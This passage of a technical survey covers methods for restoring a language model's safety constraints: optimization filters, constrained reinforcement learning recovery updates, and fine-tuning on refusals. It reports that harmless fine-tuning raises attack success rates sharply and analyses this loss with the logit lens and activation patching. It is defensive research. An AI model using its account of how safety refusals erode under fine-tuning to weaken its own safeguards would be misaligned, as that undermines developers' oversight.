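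The restoration phase can also fail. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Filter Method*, Leyffer and Vanaret (2019) prove that their restoration phase either finds an acceptable point in a finite number of steps or converges to a local minimum of the violation. The proof depends on never storing a feasible point, which keeps every stored violation positive. If restoration drives the violation toward zero, the violation therefore eventually falls far enough below every stored value for the point to be acceptable.

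Gould, Loh and Robinson (2014), in *A Filter Method with Unified Step Computation for Nonlinear Optimization*, call it "highly undesirable" to ignore the objective during restoration. Their algorithm first computes the largest predicted reduction in violation from any allowed step. It then looks for a step that also accounts for the objective f and achieves at least a fixed fraction of that reduction. In the illustration, the best possible first step lowers the violation by 0.71, and the step that accounts for f lowers it by 0.55, or 78% as much. A rule that required 75% would allow the second step.

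None of these rules enforces a capability floor. The filter accepts any new point that halves the smallest violation on the list, no matter how high its f is. The filter would need a separate check that f ≤ F, and margins larger than the sampling error, if it were applied to benchmark scores.

### Penalty functions, inexact restoration and the trust funnel

The older alternative to a filter is a penalty function, which combines the two scores into one:

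φ(θ) = f(θ) + ρ c(θ)

The algorithm accepts a step if it lowers φ by enough. The location of φ's minimum depends on the weight ρ. In the illustration, ρ = 1 puts the minimum at about (1, 0.11), where the violation is still 0.89. Any ρ of 1.8 or more puts it at the feasible point with the lowest f. The developer does not know this threshold in advance, because it is the rate at which f rises per unit of violation removed at the solution.

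The CS-RLHF theorem would require a very large ρ, but Gratton and Toint (2026), in *An objective-function-free algorithm for nonconvex stochastic optimization*, warn that this can make gradient methods extremely slow.

Filters remove the need to choose ρ and generally accept longer steps. But Gould and colleagues point out that every filter method with a convergence proof still links the two scores weakly, as the γc(old) term does in the rule above, so the difference between the two approaches is smaller than it looks.

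Inexact restoration lowers the violation in every round, without waiting for ordinary steps to fail. López (2024), in *Two-Phase Optimization for PINN Training*, adapts it to neural networks. From the current weights θ, a round has two phases:

1. Find weights θ′ with c(θ′) ≤ q c(θ), where q is a fixed number below 1.
2. Starting from θ′, find a step that does not raise f and that brings the weighted sum ωf + (1 − ω)c below its value at θ by a set multiple of c(θ). If necessary, reduce ω first, which puts more weight on the violation.

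The method is called "inexact" because its first phase does not have to reach feasibility. López used q = 0.99, so each round had to remove only 1% of the violation. López tested the method on a network of roughly 3,000 weights that learned to solve a differential equation, with one loss for the equation and another for its boundary conditions. The losses fluctuated less than under ordinary training with Adam, a standard optimizer, although both methods reached good solutions. To save computation, López left out a condition on step length, so the original method's proof of convergence no longer applies.

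The trust funnel, which Gould and Toint (2010), in *Nonlinear programming without a penalty function or a filter*, introduced, replaces the list of pairs with one number: a ceiling on the violation that never rises. When a step is mainly meant to reduce f, the algorithm accepts it if f falls roughly as predicted and the violation stays under the ceiling. When a step is mainly meant to reduce the violation, the violation itself has to fall roughly as predicted, and the algorithm then lowers the ceiling:

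c_max ← max[κ₁ c_max, c(new) + κ₂(c(old) − c(new))]

Both κ₁ and κ₂ are between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5, the ceiling is 2, and a step reduces the violation from 1.5 to 1. The new ceiling is then 1.25. Later steps may let the violation rise to 1.25 to improve f, but not back to 1.5.

Gould and Toint also use two step bounds, one for the constraints and one for the objective. This could suit language models if refusals change over much shorter distances than mathematical ability does, because a single bound would have to work for both.

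### Where small steps get stuck

All these methods rely on local information, which can run out before the model is feasible. Consider one weight x and the constraint

h(x) = x³ − 3x + 3 ≤ 0

with steps of at most 0.5. At x = 2, the violation is 5 and the slope is 9. The linearized constraint calls for a step of −0.56, which the bound shortens to −0.5. At x = 1.5, the violation is 1.875 and the slope is 3.75, so the linearized constraint calls for exactly −0.5. That leads to x = 1, where the violation is 1 and the slope is zero. The linearized constraint now reads 1 + 0·d ≤ 0, and no step of any length satisfies it.

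Yet every x below about −2.1 is feasible. Since h(x) − 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 2), the violation drops below 1 only when x is less than −2, so every step shorter than 3 from x = 1 leaves it at 1 or more. A series of small steps to the left would have to raise the violation to 5, at x = −1, before reducing it.

The point x = 1 is an infeasible stationary point, which Gould and colleagues define as a point with a positive violation where no step within some bound reduces the linearized violation. They add that any method for nonconvex problems, which can have several local minima, may end at such a point. According to Gratton and Toint, the only ways to rule this out are to search globally for the smallest violation or to restrict the problems to ones where it can't happen. A global search over billions of weights can't be done in practice.

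A stalled run therefore doesn't prove that no safe model exists. Dai and Zhang (2020) point out in *Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* that an optimization problem may have feasible solutions elsewhere even when the violation is at a local minimum. The run may not even have reached a stationary point. Wächter and Biegler describe algorithms whose steps shrink to zero at infeasible points where the violation could still fall, and their restoration phase is partly meant to prevent this. With LoRA, a run can also get stuck because the low-rank matrices allow no useful direction, even though the full set of weights does. Before giving up, a developer could train more of the weights or start from a different version of the model.

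Sometimes the limits conflict. Very low limits on both harmful answers and needless refusals, for example, might leave no feasible model. When this happens, Dai and Zhang propose minimizing the violation first and then choosing the point with the best objective among those that tie. In their example, one constraint requires x + y ≤ 1 and another requires x + y ≥ 2. They square the violations before adding them, so the total is smallest halfway between the two limits, at x + y = 1.5.

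The unsquared total c(θ) gives a different answer. It equals 1 everywhere from x + y = 1 to x + y = 2, so the objective alone determines the solution within that range, which in this example is x + y = 1. That solution meets one limit and misses the other by 1. If both limits matter, the developer should choose how to combine them before training begins.

### What the convergence theorems promise

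Wächter and Biegler's main theorem shows that if the updates continue forever, every point that the sequence keeps returning close to is feasible. At least one of these points is also stationary for f, meaning that no small change that keeps the constraints satisfied improves f to first order. Optimizers call this "global convergence" because it holds from any starting point, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best feasible point.

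Theorems of this kind generally assume that the functions are smooth, that the algorithm can compute their values and gradients exactly, and that the constraint gradients are linearly independent, at least near feasible points. Restoration must also succeed whenever the algorithm uses it, because otherwise the sequence stops.

This guarantee falls short for restoring a language model because it does not specify how many steps are needed or ensure that f will end up below the ceiling F. Leyffer and Vanaret also note that when constraints are curved, later steps can violate them again after feasibility is reached. A developer who continues improving capabilities after reaching c(θ) = 0 therefore has to keep measuring the violation.

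The attack success rate can also violate the smoothness assumption. If a model always picks its most probable token, the rate on a fixed set of prompts changes in jumps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training has to use a smooth substitute, such as the loss on example refusals or the score of a learned cost model. Any theorem then applies to the substitute, not to the attack success rate.

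### Noisy gradients and very large models

Neural network training estimates gradients from small batches of data, so the estimates contain random errors. Several algorithms from 2026 keep their guarantees when the gradient of f is noisy because they compute the normal step from the constraints alone, so the noise affects only the tangential step. O'Neill and Tang use a small step size for the tangential step and leave the normal step at full size.

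Their bound on the number of updates needed to bring the violation below a tolerance ε is on the order of 1/ε if the constraint gradients are linearly independent. Without that assumption, the bound is on the order of 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many updates. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only the size of Gᵀh, which is also zero at infeasible stationary points.

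Gratton and Toint's method takes only normal steps when the violation is large compared with the possible progress on f. They tested it on two small classification problems, a logistic regression and a network with 21 weights. The constraints required the classifier to label certain points correctly, much as a safety constraint might require a model to refuse certain prompts. All 24 runs satisfied the constraints to within 10⁻⁸, despite the noise in f.

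The proof assumes that there are no infeasible stationary points. In the experiments, Gratton and Toint rewrite each constraint h ≤ 0 as h + s = 0 with s ≥ 0, which automatically makes the constraint gradients independent. The cubic example still gets stuck at x = 1, because only a negative s would reduce the violation there and s must be nonnegative. They acknowledge that bounds can block restoration in this way.

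Wang and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 from a single sample per step, even when the noise has infinite variance and a rare batch may be wildly wrong. Their method shrinks the step bound over time and smooths the gradient with a running average. Larger batches usually helped. On one 50-dimensional problem, increasing the batch size during the run cut the average remaining error from 0.111 to 0.047. Fang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method*, extend related guarantees to inequality constraints, such as limits on a failure rate, and do not need a feasible starting point.

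All four methods assume exact knowledge of the constraints. For a language model, the constraint is usually the noisiest part of the problem, since it depends on sampled prompts, sampled answers and a fallible judge. Suppose the estimated gradient of h contains a random error as long as the true gradient. In a space with billions of dimensions, the error will be almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so a step of fixed length achieves about 71% of the reduction that an exact gradient would give. If the error is ten times as long as the true gradient, the step achieves about 10%, and nearly all of the step is random change that may damage other abilities.

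Some research allows for noisy constraints, but the guarantees are weaker. Shen, Zeng and Zhou (2025), in *Sequential Quadratic Optimization for Solving Expectation Equality Constrained Stochastic Optimization Problems*, estimate both the constraints and their gradients from samples. They prove that the distance from a stationary point shrinks in expectation (averaged over many runs). *Optimistic Noise-Aware Sequential Quadratic Programming for Equality Constrained Optimization with Rank-Deficient Jacobians* (2025) addresses noisy constraints whose gradients may also be linearly dependent. *An Interior-Point Algorithm for Continuous Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization* (2025) presents an algorithm that keeps certain inequalities true at every step, but only for the noisy measurements, so the true values may still violate them.

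A developer could remove the sampling noise by computing the loss on the same full set of prompts and example refusals at every step. The constraint would then be exact, as the 2026 methods require, but only for those prompts.

The neural networks in these experiments were also much smaller than a language model. A model with 8 billion weights is more than two million times larger than the largest of them, which López trained. No one has tested whether filters, funnels or separate normal and tangential steps would still work at that size, with an approximate H and a violation estimated from a few hundred answers. It is also unknown how often such a model would get stuck at an infeasible stationary point.

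## Recovery updates in constrained reinforcement learning

The optimization methods in the previous section mostly assume that the constraints are known exactly. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm usually has to estimate both rewards and violations from samples of behaviour. Researchers who train simulated robots under safety limits have therefore developed recovery updates. When a robot's control program breaks a limit by too much to fix in one bounded step, the algorithm switches to an update that lowers the violation.

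A recovery update differs from a recovery policy, which is a separate controller that takes over when an agent is close to danger, for instance by braking a robot that is about to hit a wall. A recovery policy leaves the main controller's weights unchanged, whereas a recovery update changes them so that the agent gets close to danger less often. The nearest equivalent of a recovery policy for a language model is a filter such as HyperSafe, which intercepts harmful prompts without making the model safer.

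### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each moment, an agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward and a cost and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. For a robot, the state might be the position and speed of each joint, and the cost might be 1 for every moment spent in a forbidden area. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected total cost is

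J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

where Cₜ is the cost at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. The expected total reward has the same form. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. J_C is an average cost, so if costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones.

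### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known algorithm for this problem, usually called CPO. The main difficulty is predicting a new policy's cost from data the old one generated. To do this, CPO uses the cost advantage, which is how much more cost to expect after a given action than after the old policy's average action in the same state. It averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states the old policy visited. This works well as long as the two policies behave similarly enough to visit similar states.

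For a neural network, CPO simplifies the problem further and solves:

maximize gᵀΔ

subject to h + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here Δ is the change in the weights, g is the gradient of the expected reward, and h = J_C − d is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The vector b is the gradient of the expected cost, which the previous section called a. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, so ½ΔᵀHΔ approximates that divergence. δ is the most that one step may change the policy's behaviour. This H measures any change in behaviour, good or bad, whereas the H in the previous section described how the capability loss curves.

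After solving this problem, CPO shortens the step if the sampled estimates show that it would still break a constraint.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, in absolute value. The second term accounts for the error from using the old policy's states. In the CPO experiments, γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01, which makes this term about 5,600ε. If each time step in a forbidden area costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.035. The bound also applies only to the exact problem, before CPO replaces the functions with simple approximations and estimates them from samples.

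### Why the guarantee needs a feasible start

CPO is a looser version of an update that penalizes divergence from the old policy heavily enough to guarantee that reward never falls and every new policy meets the limits. Each update has a solution if the current policy is feasible, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies every condition. That option is unavailable when the current policy already breaks a limit, and there may be no feasible policy close enough to reach.

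CPO's bound also assumes that the update has a solution. Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors to occasionally cause a bad step that left the update without one, and they added the recovery update for those cases. A developer restoring an unsafe model would start in this situation and might use the recovery update for most of the run.

### Deriving the recovery update

The recovery update ignores reward and reduces the cost as much as the step limit allows:

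minimize bᵀΔ subject to ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

At the solution, the gradient of the cost and the gradient of the divergence must point in opposite directions, so b + λHΔ = 0 for some positive λ. This gives Δ = −H⁻¹b/λ. The best step uses the whole allowance, and substituting this Δ into ½ΔᵀHΔ = δ gives 1/λ = √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b). The new weights are therefore

θ − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b

where θ is the current weights. H⁻¹b is the cost gradient after adjusting for how strongly each direction affects behaviour, and the square root sets the length of the step. The predicted reduction in cost is √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). CPO needs the recovery update when h is larger than this, because even the best allowed step would then leave some violation.

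CPO approximates H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors, so it never has to compute H⁻¹ or store H.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, H = diag(1, 9), b = (−1, −1) and the violation is 2. If δ = 0.1, then bᵀH⁻¹b = 1 + 1/9 ≈ 1.11, and the step is (0.424, 0.047), which removes about 0.47 of the violation. Four such steps reduce the violation from 2 to 1.53, 1.06, 0.59 and then 0.11. A single step can now reach the limit, so on the fifth step CPO returns to its normal update, which removes the rest of the violation and uses any remaining allowance to increase reward.

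### Small steps can add up to a large change

In the illustration, each step has a divergence of 0.1, so it might seem that five steps could change the policy by at most 0.5. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. After N equal steps in the same direction, the total change in the weights is NΔ, and the divergence from the starting policy is

½(NΔ)ᵀH(NΔ) = N² × ½ΔᵀHΔ = N²δ

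Five full steps would give a divergence of 2.5. Stopping exactly at the limit takes the equivalent of about 4.24 full steps and gives a divergence of 1.8, which is 18 times the allowance for one step.

Lowering δ does not reduce the total divergence. With δ = 0.001, recovery takes 43 steps instead of five, but it ends at the same point, with the same total of about 1.8, because the total depends on where the feasible policies are. The formula assumes that H stays constant. The divergence would also grow more slowly if successive steps pointed in different directions. If they were perpendicular under H, for example, the total would be only Nδ. But recovery steps are all meant to lower the same cost, so they are likely to point in similar directions.

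A developer who wants to limit the total change therefore needs a separate limit on divergence from the original model. That limit can make restoration impossible. In the illustration, no policy with a total divergence below 1.8 meets the constraint.

### Tests against primal-dual training

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay in a narrower safe area. In Gather, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid.

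The main comparison was with primal-dual training, the approach behind Safe RLHF. It adjusts the multiplier on cost, here called ν, after each update:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

A larger α makes ν adjust faster. CPO instead computes the multiplier from scratch at each update. For a fair comparison, Achiam and colleagues gave the primal-dual method the same step-size limit.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at it in the two with the point mass. Primal-dual training usually ended with a feasible policy but often overcorrected or undercorrected on the way. In Circle, the ant's cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose sharply because ν could not increase fast enough. Starting ν at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but greatly reduced its reward.

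A fixed penalty worked even worse. With a penalty of 1, the ant earned high reward in Circle but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

For restoration, the slow response of ν matters from the first update. If ν starts at zero, training at first increases reward without accounting for the violation. With the α = 0.01 used in these experiments, ν takes 50 updates to reach 1 if the violation stays at 2. Starting ν higher would help, but the developer would have to guess the right value.

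These results support recalculating the multiplier, but they do not show that CPO can repair a policy that badly violates its constraints. The ant, for example, stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run. CPO was also less reliable in later tests. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* that it failed to meet the cost limit in four tasks, which they attribute to approximation errors.

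### What happens to reward during recovery

CPO's recovery update does not account for reward. A robot can regain the lost reward later, but a developer restoring a language model's safety must also keep its capabilities above a minimum level. Later algorithms handle reward in several ways.

| Method | Reward during recovery | When recovery ends |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Ignored | One bounded step can reach the limit |
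| ACPO | Deliberately lowered, unless t = 1 | One bounded step can reach the limit |
| Constrained PPO | Preserved where possible | Cost falls below a level set under the limit |
| CRPO | Ignored | Every estimated cost is within a tolerance of its limit |
| SPACE | Increased first, then corrected for cost | No separate recovery phase |
| Cantelli-constrained optimization | Ignored | One bounded step can meet both the average and the tail limits |

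Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, add the reward gradient g to the recovery update:

Δ = −√(2δ) [t H⁻¹b / √(bᵀH⁻¹b) + (1 − t) H⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g)]

Setting t = 1 gives CPO's update. Because of the minus sign, any t below 1 also pushes reward down. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that pushing reward down also lowers cost, since the agent in their environments earns reward partly by taking risks. In their tests, t = 0.75 and t = 1 worked best.

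This reasoning is risky for a language model, which can become less helpful without becoming safer. If the two gradients are unrelated, so that bᵀH⁻¹g = 0, setting t = 0.75 gives up a quarter of the reduction in cost and lowers reward with no safety benefit.

Xuan and colleagues' constrained PPO aims to preserve reward when adjusting the probability of each sampled action. If some allowed set of changes meets the cost limit without lowering the estimated reward, the method uses the changes that reduce cost most while preserving reward. Otherwise, it uses the feasible changes that reduce reward least.

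The method also uses two cost levels to prevent constant switching. Recovery starts when the cost exceeds the limit and continues until the cost falls below a lower level. For a language model, the gap between these levels could also absorb some of the sampling error in a measured failure rate. In a test with the point mass in Circle, the version without recovery earned more reward but reached a cost of 15, well over the limit, while the full method met the limit. Xuan and colleagues have not proved that their method converges.

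*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) takes one step to increase reward if no estimated cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance η. Otherwise, it picks any cost that does and takes one step to reduce it. Each step can use any standard reinforcement learning method, and the starting policy does not have to satisfy the constraints.

When the policy is a table with a separate number for every state and action, CRPO is guaranteed to shrink both the shortfall in reward and the remaining violation in proportion to 1/√T from any starting point, where T is the number of updates. Making either ten times smaller can therefore take 100 times as many updates. The guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from those that passed the tolerance test, not to the last policy.

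A table can't be used for language because it would need an entry for every possible text. Xu and colleagues also prove a version of their result for two-layer networks, but with an extra error proportional to m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. In two simulated control tasks with two constraints each, CRPO met the limits much sooner than primal-dual training and then stayed close to them.

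Reducing one constraint violation at a time can make another worse. *LOCU* (2026) addresses this by averaging the gradients of all the broken constraints, with weights chosen to make the average as short as possible. If the average is not zero, a small step in the opposite direction reduces every violation. The method also keeps satisfied constraints from getting worse, according to a linear approximation. This could be useful when a model fails in several categories of harm, or when reducing harmful answers makes it refuse too many harmless requests.

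Gradient noise is another reason not to correct a violation too quickly. *CSPO* (2026) starts from the smallest update that would return the policy to its limit, but warns that removing the whole violation at once can be too aggressive when the gradient is noisy.

### Staying close to an unsafe policy

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, study how to learn from a baseline policy that may break the constraints. The baseline might come from recordings of a human driver, for example. Their method, SPACE, does not start from the baseline's weights. It trains a separate policy and uses the baseline as a guide, with three operations in each update:

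1. Take a bounded step to increase reward.
2. Move the policy to within a set distance of the baseline.
3. Move it to the nearest policy that meets the linearized cost limit.

If the allowed distance is too small, no policy can satisfy both the second and third operations. SPACE therefore increases the distance whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update. The increase is proportional to the square of the violation, which gives the policy more freedom the further it is over the limit.

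Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two robot tasks, two traffic-control tasks and a car-racing game. It was the only method they tried that met the cost limits in every task. With its growing distance, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward in the Circle task as a version with a fixed distance.

The KL penalty in RLHF can create the same conflict, because in restoration it keeps the new model close to an unsafe one. A strong fixed penalty preserves both the model's abilities and its bad behaviour, so a developer might relax the penalty if the violation stops falling.

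But SPACE does not cap the movements in its second and third operations. In the two-weight illustration, the third operation could reach the limit in one update, with a divergence of 1.8. A developer who wanted bounded steps would have to add a cap.

### Putting the average first, then the tail

Most of these algorithms limit average cost, but a developer may care more about how often the cost is unacceptably high. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) requires that the total cost C exceed a level ℓ with probability at most p. If C is the harm score of an answer and ℓ is the threshold for calling it unsafe, then p is the maximum allowed failure rate.

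Their method relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity is far above its average. For a cost with average μ and standard deviation σ, the limit is certain to hold if μ is at most ℓ and

(1/p − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For p = 2%, the left side is 49σ², so the average must be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The stricter condition works for any distribution with that average and standard deviation.

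The update depends on what one bounded step can achieve:

- If no step can bring the average cost within ℓ, reduce the average as much as possible.
- If a step can do that but cannot satisfy the Cantelli condition, get as close to the condition as possible while keeping the average within ℓ.
- If a step can satisfy both, choose the one that increases reward most.

The order makes sense because the Cantelli condition works only if the average cost is within ℓ. But only the last kind of update has a worst-case bound on how far it can miss that condition. The first kind has a weaker bound on the average cost, which limits how much it can rise in one update but does not ensure that it falls. Both bounds become very loose as the discount factor approaches 1.

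Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, with a 2% limit on the probability of exceeding ℓ. In the second half of training, this probability averaged 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, compared with 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% for a version of CPO trained to limit the same probability. But the new method's caution reduced its reward, which was 81 on a task where the ant had a limited battery, while CPO earned 203.

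In two of the three tasks, every run ended without fully satisfying the Cantelli condition, although most met the 2% limit. A developer who waited for the model to meet this condition might keep sacrificing capability after the model was safe enough.

### An extra assumption for infeasible starts

Convergence proofs also have to account for the algorithm getting stuck. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the reward and cost with quadratic approximations, updated with new samples at each step. The algorithm optimizes the approximate reward subject to the approximate limit. If no policy meets that limit, the algorithm raises it by the smallest amount α that makes the problem solvable. It then moves the policy part of the way to the solution.

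The theorem concerns any policy that the updates keep returning close to. With probability 1, such a policy is a stationary point of the original problem. This requires smooth functions, suitably shrinking step sizes, and some policy that is strictly within the limit according to the final approximation. It also requires one of two further conditions:

- The starting policy is feasible.
- Every stationary point of the problem "minimize α subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d + α" is feasible.

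The second condition rules out infeasible stationary points, such as x = 1 in the previous section's cubic example. Without it, training that starts from an infeasible point may end at one of them. A developer cannot check this condition for a large neural network, because that would require knowing every point where training could get stuck.

The second condition is no longer needed once training reaches any feasible policy, because that policy can serve as a new starting point. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest trying several starting points. They tested the algorithm on a control problem with 15 state variables and 8 controls, and chose an infeasible starting policy. Every run reached a feasible policy, and the run they plot did so after about 100 updates. On average, the method needed about 600 updates to come within 0.02% of the best objective value it found, compared with about 5,500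 for a primal-dual method. But this is a small, well-understood problem, so the results give little idea of how often a language model would get stuck.

### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments used a language model, and the networks were tiny by comparison. The policies Achiam and colleagues trained had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. Still, some parts of the problem are easier for language models. A robot can damage something while its policy is infeasible, so researchers want every policy during training to be safe. A language model under repair can give harmful answers to a judge but not to the public, so for restoration the feasibility of the final model matters much more than that of the intermediate ones.

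The main term in CPO's bound may also disappear when the model answers a single prompt and the developer treats the whole answer as one action. The prompts then do not depend on the model's weights, and γ can be zero, which removes the term. The errors from linearization and sampling remain. This simplification does not work for long conversations or for agents that use tools, because the model's early actions affect what it sees later.

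The step size δ needs more care, because a value that worked for robots doesn't indicate the right value for a language model. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A cap of 0.01 on a 500-token answer therefore allows an average of only 0.00002 per token, while the same cap on each token would allow a total of 5.

The developer's choice of prompts for computing H also matters. In CPO, both b and H come from the states that the current policy visits. If a developer computed both from harmful prompts, the cap would limit how much the model's answers to those prompts could change but might allow large changes elsewhere. Computing b from harmful prompts and H from ordinary ones would come closer to the goal of restoration, which is to change the model's answers to harmful prompts without changing its answers to ordinary ones. Even then, benchmark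 scores could still fall despite a small divergence.

Computation is another obstacle, because each recovery update needs repeated products with H, and each product takes about as much as an extra training pass. CRPO's rule would be the easiest to adopt, because it only changes which loss the next step reduces. But its steps to reduce constraint violations do not account for capability, and its guarantee does not extend to large language models.

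Estimating b becomes harder as the model gets safer. Tangri and Calliess show that when the constraint is a failure rate p estimated from n samples, the variance of the estimated gradient divided by the squared size of the gradient is proportional to 1/(pn). A batch of 1,000 answers contains about 100 unsafe answers to learn from when the failure rate is 10%, but only about ten when it is 1%. The last part of restoration may therefore need much larger batches than the first.

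Some very unsafe models have the opposite problem. If a model complies with every harmful request in a batch, and the judge scores each answer only as safe or unsafe, all the answers have the same cost. The estimated advantages are all zero, so b is zero and the recovery update has no direction. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the trainer supplies the refusals.

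## Fine-tuning a language model back to safe behaviour

Published methods for repairing language models are usually much simpler than the algorithms in the last two sections. Researchers fine-tune the unsafe model on a few harmful requests paired with refusals and stop after a few dozen steps. They use a low learning rate but no explicit step bound, filter or multiplier. On several common models, this brings the measured violation to zero within minutes. It is less certain whether the repaired model would pass a different safety test or stay safe after further fine-tuning.

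### Losing and regaining refusals

Guo and colleagues measured both the damage and the repair on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They started with the developers' chat versions and made two safer versions of each, one trained on 256 harmful requests and the other on about 10,000, with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned all six models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, updating every weight. The table gives the attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

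| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% |

The extra safety training gave little protection. With 256 extra examples, both models ended up less safe than with none. Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, did similar damage, with final rates between 64.5% and 79.6%. A Llama model aligned with DPO went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples, and only to 67.9% after 5,000.

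Screening fine-tuning data by its gradients reduces the damage to safety but does not prevent it. A common explanation for the damage is that a few unusual examples have gradients that push against safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. These still raised the attack success rate of the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for a random 100.

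The repair was just as quick. Ten safety examples returned the models to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example one. With batches of eight and five passes through the data, 10 examples take about 10 updates and 50 take about 35. A developer could easily test the model after every update.

The larger fine-tune may have needed so few extra safety examples because it had not removed refusals any more thoroughly than the smaller one. However, it had damaged the model's knowledge much more. One Llama model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the repair, which trained only refusals, recovered little of that loss.

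The 0% figures come from HEx-PHI alone. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples failed about 9.5% of the time even before the harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues ran StrongREJECT before and after the damage but not after the repair, so it is unclear how the repaired models would score on it.

### Why so few examples are enough

Guo and colleagues argue that a model can stop refusing harmful requests but still recognize them. In their account, fine-tuning on harmless data leaves that recognition in place but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. Repair takes little training because the model has to relearn only the last part of the process.

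The evidence comes from the model's internal activity. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector of numbers that represents the text so far. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's vector to see which words the model favours at that point.

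Guo and colleagues calculated a refusal margin by subtracting the highest score among a set of compliance words from the highest score among a set of refusal words. The margin is positive when the model leans toward refusing. In the safe Llama model, it became positive near the last layer. In the damaged model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

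They then used activation patching to look for the cause. They ran the safe and damaged models on the same prompt, copied the safe model's vector at one layer into the damaged model, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The effect of a patch is:

(patched margin − damaged margin) / (safe margin − damaged margin)

For example, if the damaged model's margin is −4, the safe model's is 6 and the patch produces 5, the effect is 0.9. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. Copying the damaged model's last-layer vector into the safe model made its margin negative.

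The 96.9% restored by patching after the last layer is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Only the conversion into word scores remains at that point, so copying the safe model's vector copies almost the entire result, and the figure would be close to 100% wherever the damage was. The smaller effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative. The damaged model's later layers received the safe model's vector and still failed to produce the full refusal margin, which points to damage in those layers. But the patch replaced the vector at only one position in the text, so the later layers could also have picked up damaged information from the rest of the prompt.

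Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to small changes in the weights. In one weight matrix of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after the harmless fine-tuning, while the equivalent measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They interpret the rise as the reason refusals fail. But the measure depends on squared gradients of the refusal's log probability, which tend to grow as the refusal becomes less likely, so the rise could instead be a result of losing refusals. Either way, a large gradient toward refusal helps explain why a few small steps can bring it back.

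The simplest evidence that the Llama models kept the ability to complete a refusal comes from forcing their responses to begin with "I'm sorry". This prefix more than halved the attack success rate of the model fine-tuned with 256 extra safety examples, and lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model fine-tuned with 10,000. The prefix teaches the models nothing, so they must already have had this ability. This does not prove that they recognized the harm, because a model that has just apologized may go on to refuse any request. Testing the same prefix on harmless requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

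### Restoring safety with one example

*Safety at One Shot* reduces the training data to a single refusal. It chooses the example by bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem fine-tunes the damaged model on a candidate example s. The outer problem picks the s that minimizes, apart from a regularization term:

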